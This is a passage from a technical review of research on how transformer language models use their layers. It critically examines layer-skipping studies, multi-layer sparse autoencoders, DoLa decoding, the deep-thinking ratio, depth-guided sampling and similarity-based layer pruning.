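There is some causal evidence for sharpening. Running a block of five layers twice lowered the entropy of the output when the block came from the second half of the model. But on questions about family relationships, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that the entropy of the logit-lens predictions fell and then rose again in the final layers, and that the total probability of family words dipped in almost all the models. The last layers may therefore sharpen some predictions and spread out others.

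The robustness results are also narrow in scope because each test altered only one or two layers, and small losses can add up. If every deletion independently preserved 95% of the top predictions, ten deletions would preserve about 60%. The main measurements also used ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and tested a range of tasks. Early layers mattered most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text. The results varied with the metric and the model.

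Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### A change halfway through the network

An unchanged top prediction doesn't show whether later layers used the deleted layer's output. Csordás and colleagues tested this directly, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school math problems from GSM8K. They repeated much of the analysis on the 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models.

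The analysis started from the drop in the relative size of the updates near the middle of the network, described in the first section. Some decline is expected even without training because, as in the earlier null model, every layer's output has the same expected length at initialisation. The relative size after l layers is then 1/√l, which is 0.22 after 20 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 near the end. This decline is smooth, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop.

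The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. After a few early layers, updates in the first half usually point partly against the existing state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half, they point partly along it, which would strengthen existing features. Updates unrelated to the state would have a cosine of zero with it throughout. The interpretation is rough because one update can erase some features while writing new ones, and the cosine doesn't register the new ones.

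Next, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed:

effect of layer s on layer l = |u(l) − u′(l)| / |u(l)|

Here u(l) is the normal update and u′(l) is the update after skipping layer s. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the output probabilities. They conclude that the late layers each adjust the current prediction without building much on one another.

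A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect on later layers' updates, except for a few layers near the top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half. So the late layers seem to compute little that the model reuses for future tokens.

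Using the maximum makes the small effects convincing for these ten problems, since no token showed a large one. But two features of the test make small effects more likely in late layers. A late update is small relative to the stream, so skipping it barely changes what the next layers receive. Adding random vectors of the same relative size at early and late layers would show how much of the difference this explains. Also, in the second version, a layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the effect must shrink to zero by the last layer, though the architecture doesn't require it to shrink by the middle.

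The results for Qwen 3 8B and 14B were similar but less pronounced. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers hardly built on each other's computations from previous tokens, and the model began to combine them only at around layer 40. It also appeared to use all its layers.

The position of the change also depends on how one measures it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied three rules to Qwen2.5 models. These are the results for GSM8K, as percentages of the depth:

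| Model | Update starts to point along the state | Logit-lens KL falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap with the output exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By these rules, the change comes well after the middle. But the KL rule can fail badly. For a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it placed the change at 7% of the depth on GSM8K and 89% on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens rules are somewhat unstable.

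Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models compute anything new. They trained 1,344 linear maps, one for each pair of layers, to predict the states of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. The test covered only one pair of models, and a map can predict most of a state while missing a small part that only the larger model computes.

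### Do harder problems use more depth?

If a model solves a problem in steps, later steps should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by replacing one token's state after a given layer with an average state and measuring the change in the answer. The replacement stops affecting the answer at the depth where the model no longer needs that token's information. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in an arithmetic question affected the answer until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps did not keep affecting it to a greater depth than the others. The pattern for a two-step factual question was less clear.

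They also summarised the skipping experiments in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(l):

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

For four layers with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0, and reversing the importances raises it to 3.0. Csordás and colleagues computed the score for mathematics problems of different difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts, using 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty in either set. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics. Models trained for long chains of reasoning did not use more depth per token than the models they came from.

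This doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use more layers. That evidence comes from inspecting individual examples.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* argues that the earlier tests averaged over too many answer tokens and defined difficulty too loosely. Its own stories have one-word answers and involve 2 to 10 relationships. To trace information through the layers, the researchers changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model gave a different answer. They then copied single states from the original run into the changed run and measured the recovery:

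recovery = (D(patched) − D(changed)) / (D(original) − D(changed))

D is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If D is 3 in the original run, −1 in the changed run and 2 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 4 points lost, and the recovery is 0.75. Negative recoveries count as zero.

Restoring the changed word's embedding always gives full recovery, as does restoring the last position's state after the final layer, so the informative results come from the layers in between. There, a fall in recovery at the changed word means its information has moved elsewhere, and a rise at the last position means the information has arrived there.

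In most pretrained models, information left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories. It also reached the last position earlier on average, but not in stories with a wider mix of relationships. In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, information started moving earlier and finished later in longer stories, so these models used more layers for harder problems. The patching experiments used at most 30 stories per setting. They suggest that how many layers a model uses can depend on difficulty, but the effect is limited in pretrained models.

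A failed patch is not evidence that the patched position was unimportant. In the fine-tuned models, changing "uncle" back to "brother" at one position restored the answer much less often than the reverse change did. By then, information about "uncle" had spread to other positions, so replacing one state did not remove all of it.

### Similar states with different features

High similarity between adjacent layers can mislead even when the measurement is correct. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features because many correspond to recognisable concepts. They usually train one autoencoder per layer, which makes it hard to tell whether two layers contain the same feature.

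Lawson, Farnik and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the states from all of a model's layers in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). For Pythia 70M, whose states have 512 dimensions, the main version had 32,768 features, at most 32 of which could be active per state. Because the stream preserves what layers add and states at adjacent layers were similar, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones.

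Over 10 million tokens, most features appeared at several layers, but for any one token, a feature was usually active at only one layer. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for half the tokens and only at layer 9 for the rest, the variance of its layer number is 9 over all the tokens but 0 for each token. In the real models, the average variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of a feature's variance over all tokens. That overall variance was large, at 54 to 88% of the variance for all features combined.

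The states can stay similar while their features change because small updates keep the cosine high, as an earlier section showed, and the autoencoder can use only a few features for each state. For example, two states 20 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.94, but if the dictionary contains a direction along each state and the autoencoder may use only one, it will give them different features. The turnover in features could therefore mean that the model replaces one piece of information with another, which cosine similarity fails to show, or that the autoencoder represents the same information with a different feature after a slight rotation.

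Lawson and colleagues tested part of this by passing the states through tuned lenses before encoding them, which should bring the layers' coordinates closer together. For a single token, features then stayed active across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. The drift that a tuned lens corrects is therefore not the main cause, although tuned lenses are trained to match the final prediction rather than to align everything in the state. A useful further check would compare the directions of the features that switch off with the directions of those that replace them. If they are nearly parallel, much of the turnover is relabelling.

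### Similar states with different predictions

Similarity can also mislead because two states can become more alike while the predictions made from them become more different. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026) compared the same ambiguous word, such as "bank", in two sentences. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's two states rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in the late layers. The KL divergence between the two predictions kept rising, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance rose from 0.38 to 0.63, then fell to 0.42. Llama-3.2-3B showed a smaller rise and fall.

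Cosine distance can also be a poor guide to differences in predictions in the toy model. Its unembedding ignores the third number, so the middle-layer states (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, −2) give identical predictions despite a cosine distance of 1.33. The late states (5, 1, 10) and (1, 5, 10) have a distance of only 0.13, but without normalisation one gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 0.98.

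To test whether the late states still mattered, the researchers patched the state from one sentence into the run on the other. They counted how many of the ten most likely tokens matched those of the source sentence. The match was 23 to 34% in the early layers, 66 to 79% in the middle and at least 95% in the late layers for words with unrelated meanings. The selection rules allowed a match of up to 40% before any patching, so the early figures may reflect no effect. The late figure is close to guaranteed if the prediction comes from the patched position, since few layers remain to change it. The middle layers are the most informative because patching a single state there already carried over most of the source sentence's predictions.

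The rising KL curve is less reliable. The study describes multiplying the hidden states directly by the unembedding and doesn't mention the final normalisation. If that step was skipped, growth in the magnitude of the hidden states could raise the KL by itself, as the section on readouts explained. Skipping it would also help explain the non-finite KL values mentioned earlier.

The distances probably also don't measure how the models resolve a word's meaning. A word's state depends only on the word itself and the text before it, so the states at "pen" must be identical in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which are both among the sentences. In other pairs the openings differ, but the words that settle the meaning still come after the ambiguous word.

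As a control, the researchers measured the distance between a word's states in two orderings of the same sentence, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, so their states should be closer even if ambiguity has no effect. A better control would replace the ambiguous word in each original pair of sentences with an unambiguous one. These problems weaken the study's claims about meaning more than its warning about cosine similarity, because swapping late states still swapped the predictions even though the states had become more alike.

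## Using divergence to choose outputs and remove layers

Researchers also compare layers to pick the next token during generation, to choose among several complete answers, and to decide which layers to delete so that the model takes less compute to run. We can test how useful the comparisons are for these purposes by measuring whether the answers improve and whether the smaller model still works.

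### DoLa: contrasting an early layer with the last

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues introduced DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) to reduce factual errors. They had measured the JS divergence between the final layer's prediction and those of earlier layers. For function words and words copied from the prompt, the divergence was already close to zero in the middle layers, but for names and dates it stayed high into the upper layers. They took this as a sign that the upper layers were still adding factual knowledge, so they designed DoLa to amplify what those layers add.

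At each token, DoLa works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens to a set of candidate early layers.
2. Choose the candidate whose prediction has the largest JS divergence from the final one. Call it layer M.
3. Discard every token to which the final layer gives less than a tenth of the top token's probability.
4. Score each remaining token x by how much its probability has grown since layer M, and apply softmax to the scores:

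score(x) = log p_final(x) − log p_M(x)

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". The final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.40, and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens. Layer M gives the two cities 0.30 and 0.05. From layer M to the final layer, the probability of "Sydney" grows by a factor of 1.5 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 8, so after softmax "Canberra" has a probability of 8/9.5, or 0.84. Without the third step, a nonsense token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score higher than "Canberra", because its probability would have grown a thousandfold.

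DoLa raised the scores of Meta's original LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

But DoLa promotes whatever the later layers add, true or false. In the letter-counting study described earlier, late layers pushed models towards a habitual answer. If those layers raise a wrong "1" from 0.20 to 0.50 and lower the correct "2" from 0.40 to 0.30, the contrast makes the error worse by raising the share of "1" in the two digits' combined probability from 0.63 to 0.77.

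The choice of layer M can also be fragile, because when several early layers are close to the JS limit of 1 bit, tiny differences determine which one DoLa picks. The layer with the largest divergence may also be the one that the logit lens decodes least accurately. A nearly flat distribution from that layer does no harm, since dividing by nearly equal numbers barely changes the tokens' relative probabilities, but an uneven, noisy one adds its noise to the output.

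### The deep-thinking ratio

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the longer answers are often worse. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted a better measure of effort than length. They assume that a token needs more computation if its prediction settles only in the last layers. In their heatmap of one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, predictions for words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while those for the numbers after "+" or "=" and for the final answer settle late. This resembles the pattern behind DoLa.

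Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each generated token, compute D(l), the JS divergence between the logit-lens prediction at layer l and the final prediction.
2. Find the first layer where D(l) is 0.5 or less.
3. If that layer is in the last 15% of the network, count the token as a deep-thinking token.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of an answer's tokens that meet this condition. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, the last 15% begins at layer 31.

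This is the arrival rule from the section on single tokens. Chen and colleagues apply it to the running minimum of D, which they describe as a strict notion of settling. But the running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as D, so the rule picks the same layer with either one and still misses later revisions.

The paper doesn't state a unit for the threshold, but the unit must be bits, because the paper also tests a threshold of 0.75 and JS in nats can't exceed 0.693. A threshold of 0.5 bits is loose. If the final layer gives a token a probability of 1, an earlier layer meets this threshold by giving that token a probability of about 0.3.

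The rule also doesn't check for what the paper calls deep thinking, which is sustained revision of a prediction in the deeper layers. A token counts even if the logit lens just can't decode its prediction until layer 31. The published formula leaves out the final normalisation, which may make the decoding less accurate.

### How strong is the link with accuracy?

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were GPT-OSS models in two sizes, each run at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each variant answered every question 25 times.

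For each model and benchmark, the answers were sorted by deep-thinking ratio into five equal bins, and the ratio was correlated with accuracy across the bins. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 settings. The best confidence measure was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's final predictions are from giving every token the same probability. Its average correlation was 0.605. Ranking answers from longest to shortest gave 0.594.

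The deep-thinking ratio beat self-certainty in 20 of the 32 settings and shortness in 20. Its correlation was negative in 2 settings, compared with 3 for each of the other two measures.

The deep-thinking ratio's advantage over shortness comes from a single model variant, GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level, whose longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, the average for shortness rises to 0.75, while the average for the deep-thinking ratio falls slightly to 0.68. Chen and colleagues reasonably object that reversing the sign of length is a choice made after seeing the results, although other researchers had already reported that shorter answers are often more accurate.

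Correlations over five bins also make the relationship look stronger than it is for individual answers. If accuracy rises evenly from 40% in the lowest bin to 44% in the highest, the correlation can be 1 even though the ratio barely predicts whether a given answer is right. With five unrelated points, a correlation beyond ±0.88 occurs about 5% of the time by chance, and only 12 of the 32 correlations exceed 0.88. The large number of positive values is better evidence of some relationship, though the settings aren't independent because they share questions and models.

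More seriously, the bins appear to combine answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its ratio is about 20% on the easy questions and 15% on the hard ones, but among answers to the same question, the ratio is unrelated to correctness. Accuracy will rise steeply across the bins, but choosing the highest-ratio answer to each question won't improve it. Answer length has the same problem, since harder questions usually lead to longer answers. Calculating correlations separately for each question would remove this effect.

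### The measure and the reasoning level

Chen and colleagues also replaced JS with two other measures, using GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level. The correlations with accuracy were:

| Measure of distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence, final layer first | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine distance between hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |

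On AIME 2025, answers with more deep-thinking tokens were more accurate when JS was used to identify those tokens, but less accurate when KL was used. Chen and colleagues suggest that KL is numerically unstable and can become artificially small when an early prediction is flat. KL can be unstable, as an earlier section explained, but a flat early prediction makes it large in the direction they use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a confident final prediction, it would be more than 10 nats.

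The threshold is more likely to be part of the explanation. The paper applies the same settings to all three measures, but a threshold of 0.5 means something different for each. When the final layer is certain of a token, the JS rule accepts an early layer that gives that token a probability of about 0.3, while the KL rule requires 0.61 if KL is measured in nats and 0.71 if it is measured in bits. For cosine, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The comparison therefore changes the strictness of the rule as well as the measure. A fairer test would adjust each threshold so that all three rules flag the same share of tokens.

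In its check of the JS settings, the paper reports that starting the deep region at a lower layer reduces the ratio. This is puzzling because, by the paper's definition, a lower start adds layers to the region, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same.

Results at different reasoning levels also cast doubt on the ratio as a measure of effort. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher levels but had lower ratios. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher levels spread computation over more tokens instead of more layers, and that the longer answers enlarge the denominator. But longer answers lower the ratio only if the added tokens are less likely to settle late than the others. The researchers conclude that the ratio may not be comparable between models or reasoning levels.

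Their geometry example shows the same tension. The correct answer had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% (about 710) were deep-thinking tokens. An incorrect answer had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% (about 3,850) were deep-thinking tokens. If each deep-thinking token represents effort, the incorrect answer took over five times as much.

### Choosing answers with the ratio

Selecting among answers to the same question avoids the problem with the bins. Chen and colleagues had models begin 48 answers per question and computed the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each. They finished only the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote among those. The usual method, self-consistency, finishes all 48 answers before voting. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level, the accuracies in per cent were:

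| Answers in the vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Half, by self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Half, by deep-thinking ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

On AIME 2025, the ratio raised accuracy by 2 points over the full vote's 92.7% and cut the number of generated tokens by 49%. But a second table in the paper lists the full vote's accuracy as 90.0%, with exactly the same token count. The 2.7-point difference between these baselines is larger than the gain. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the gain is less than one extra correct answer on average.

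Nearly all of the saving comes from finishing only half the answers, which any selection method would achieve. The table lacks a row for 24 answers chosen at random, so we can't tell whether the ratio selects better answers or whether 24 votes are almost as good as 48. Self-certainty can't stand in for random selection, because on AIME 2025 it did worse than voting over all 48 answers and may have selected worse answers than chance.

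It is also odd that 50 tokens are enough. In the paper's geometry example, the model spends its first 50 tokens restating the problem. With so few tokens, the ratio can change only in steps of 2 percentage points. On AIME 2025, openings of 100 to 2,000 tokens gave lower accuracies, between 92.0% and 92.7%, and full answers gave 94.0%. The researchers chose 50 tokens from these results and then included AIME 2025 in the main comparison, so the gain there may be partly due to that choice. This problem is less likely to affect the other benchmarks, but the gains for GPT-OSS-120B on them are below 1 point.

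A second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, gained about 3 points on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 and 2 points on GPQA, and matched the full vote on AIME 2024. The ratio never did worse than the full vote in these eight comparisons, so the method may well be useful for saving computation. The evidence that it works by detecting deeper thought is much weaker.

### A depth score tested on individual answers

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, tested a related score on individual answers. They measure the entropy of each token's logit-lens prediction at every fourth layer. A token settles at the first of these layers where the entropy is 0.25 nats or less, or at the last layer if it never gets that low. The score is the average settling layer over the answer, as a fraction of the network's depth, and computing it requires no comparison with the final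 layer.

The idea came from comparing base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while in the further-trained version it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. Meng and colleagues therefore expected that a base model's correct answers would also settle in later layers than its incorrect ones.

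They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they grouped the answers by score, accuracy rose from 17% in the lowest group to 41% in the highest. But a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 60% of the time (an AUC of about 0.6), compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation between score and correctness was about 0.15. A relationship can therefore look strong in grouped averages and still be of little use for judging one answer. This is the main worry about the five-bin results above, so it would be useful to know the AUC for the deep-thinking ratio too.

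The score may also partly measure ordinary uncertainty. If the final layer gives one token 93% probability and another 7%, the entropy is just above 0.25 nats, so the token counts as settling at the last layer. An answer with several possible wordings will then score higher, even if the choice between them doesn't affect the reasoning.

Used alone to pick an answer, the score did worse than likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. On the 500 problems, picking by depth gave 63.2% accuracy and picking by likelihood gave 68.4%. Meng and colleagues therefore combined the two:

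total = 4 · log-likelihood + 5 · depth score

The method repeatedly regenerates an answer from a random position onwards and decides whether to keep the new version, favouring versions with a higher total. The depth score is at most 1, so it mainly affects the choice between answers with similar likelihoods. Adding the depth term raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.7% on these problems. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, including this one, by a median of about 4 points. The extra measurements added only 8.8% to the running time.

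Meng and colleagues argue that a weak signal can add up over many accept-or-reject decisions. This is plausible, but the gains are surprisingly large for such a small term. If two answers differ by 0.05 in depth score, the term changes the total by 0.25, as much as a 0.06-nat difference in the log-likelihood of the entire answer would. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B on a programming test, was 14.7 points. The paper doesn't report how much each result varies between runs, so a replication that also tries a random tie-breaker would help.

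Other measures of depth may show no relationship with correctness. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a depth score from the sizes of the hidden states at each layer. On 500 school mathematics problems, its correlation with correctness was 0.03. More than 90% of the scores fell within a range of 0.01, so the score had little chance of separating right answers from wrong ones.

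### Does the ratio pick out important tokens?

If late settling marks difficult steps, the flagged tokens should be a fairly small and recognisable group. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) tests this in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It uses the same thresholds as Chen and colleagues, but requires the prediction to stay settled and applies the final normalisation.

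Their rule flagged 46 to 76% of all tokens, most often spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". They conclude that the ratio flags too many tokens to discriminate between them on its own. The result also seems to contradict the heatmap from Chen and colleagues, where function words settled early.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The staying rule always flags at least as many tokens as the arrival rule, and the two studies used different models. Commas and "the" are also among the most frequent tokens in English text, so they will probably lead any list that includes half of all tokens. To find out whether function words tend to settle late, we would need to compare the share of all occurrences of "the" that the rule flags with the share for numbers or names.

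Yauw and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of important tokens. They estimated how strongly each token's final hidden state depends on the correct answer and kept the tokens with unusually high values. These made up 1 to 3% of tokens and included words such as "So", "Wait" and "First". On average, 82% of them were also deep by the settling rule, which the researchers take as decisive evidence that important tokens need more computation.

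But a rule that flags half to three-quarters of all tokens will also flag roughly that share of any random set, so the baseline for the overlap is the share flagged for the same model and task. For the Llama model, the overlaps of 72% on logic questions and 78% on commonsense questions exceed 67%, the highest flagged share in the range Yauw and colleagues give. That model's overlap on code was 63%, which may be no better than chance.

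### Removing layers that look redundant

Similarity between layers is also a common guide to making models smaller. ShortGPT, which Men and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each layer a score called block influence:

block influence = 1 − cos(state entering the layer, state leaving it)

It then deletes the layers with the lowest scores. In the same year, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al.) removed a block of consecutive layers and then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. It found that some models could lose up to half their layers this way.

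Block influence, like any measure based on the cosine between neighbouring layers, depends on the size of the running sum. In the null model of unrelated, equally long updates, block influence falls from 0.29 at layer 2 to 0.02 at layer 28. If half the layers had to be cut from such a model, ShortGPT would remove the second half, even though every layer adds the same amount of new material.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) argues that scoring layers one at a time also ignores the similarity between distant layers. It compares every pair of layers in thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, there were 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that similarity is far more common between distant layers.

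Most of that ratio comes from the number of possible pairs. A 28-layer model has 27 adjacent pairs and 351 non-adjacent ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the adjacent pairs (96%) passed the threshold, compared with 125 of the non-adjacent ones (36%), so adjacent layers were much more likely to be similar. A threshold of 0.8 is also low for CKA with only 512 texts. By the approximation given earlier, unrelated noise with Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions would score 0.87. The error for real states should be smaller, but a debiased CKA would give a better count.

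The method doesn't depend on this threshold. To halve a 28-layer model, it divides the layers into 14 groups by similarity, keeps the layer with the highest block influence in each group, and briefly fine-tunes the result. Usama and Jung measured perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.7 to 26.7 with their method and to 44.9 with ShortGPT. Their method's average perplexity was lower than ShortGPT's for twelve of the thirteen models, and the difference was statistically significant for ten.

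The advantage appeared only with heavy pruning. When Usama and Jung removed only about a third of the layers from three of the models, either ShortGPT or a method that shares weights between neighbouring layers did slightly better.

### Cosine or CKA for grouping layers

On Qwen2.5-7B, grouping layers by cosine similarity gave a perplexity of 35.0 after fine-tuning, and grouping them by CKA gave 48.9. Before fine-tuning, the perplexities were 288 with cosine similarity and 1,481 with CKA. These numbers differ from the main result because both versions kept the layer in each group that was most similar to the others. Usama and Jung suggest that cosine similarity preserves differences between individual texts that CKA averages away.

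This comparison uses one model and one random seed. Another table gives 39.0 after fine-tuning for what appears to be the same pruned model as the 35.0, so the final figure can vary by several points between runs. The gap between cosine and CKA is larger than that, but the method switched to CKA for four of the thirteen models because cosine put 46 to 58% of their layers into one group. The rule for switching sensibly uses only the similarity map, not the test results.

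Mistral-7B was the one model where ShortGPT had the lower perplexity, 28.4 against 32.2. Usama and Jung attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can look. They argue that averaging a text's states loses the resulting differences between positions. When they compared all the tokens with CKA instead, perplexity fell to 29.9. But the window can't have restricted attention in this experiment, because their texts had only 128 tokens and the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096. They also found that 5% of positions held 68% of the variation between positions in Mistral, compared with about 15% in other models. A few extreme tokens may be distorting the averages, and plotting the length of the state at each position would be a simple check.

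### What removal shows about redundancy

When ShortGPT removed half of Qwen2.5-7B's layers, perplexity rose to 176,657, which is worse than giving equal probability to every token in the model's vocabulary of about 152,000. This suggests that the original model relied on the deleted layers. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 42.5, so the remaining layers could learn to make up for much of the loss.

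Similar layers aren't interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 8B, Usama and Jung kept one layer from each group of similar layers, and compared two ways of choosing it while leaving the groups the same. Keeping the layer with the highest block influence gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the one most similar to the others gave 450, even after fine-tuning.

Removing layers and then retraining is therefore better evidence of which layers a model can do without than of what each layer does in normal use. Deleting a single layer without retraining, as in the experiments in the previous section, comes closer to showing what that layer normally does.

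Even the repaired models lose a lot. For Qwen2.5-7B at half depth, Usama and Jung report the following accuracies on five multiple-choice tests. The last column shows how much of the original model's advantage over random guessing remains:

| Test | Original | Half the layers | Guessing | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 79.8% | 61.8% | 25% | 67% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next event) | 78.1% | 54.2% | 25% | 55% |
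| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 80.2% | 66.5% | 50% | 55% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 54.2% | 38.4% | 25% | 46% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 72.4% | 56.8% | 50% | 30% |

The model kept more of its ability on easy science questions than on hard ones, and lost most of its ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. Raw accuracy alone would hide the loss on pronouns, because accuracy fell by fewer percentage points on WinoGrande, which tests this ability, than on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag.

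These accuracies need independent confirmation. For models reduced to a third of their layers, the paper reports averages as low as 21% on the same five tests, although random guessing would average 35%. A badly damaged model should score close to guessing, so the scoring may be flawed.

The study also doesn't test mathematical reasoning or texts longer than 2,048 tokens. The lack of reasoning tests is an important gap because *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that reasoning depends heavily on middle and deep layers. A pruned model could keep a reasonable perplexity and still fail at problems that take several steps.
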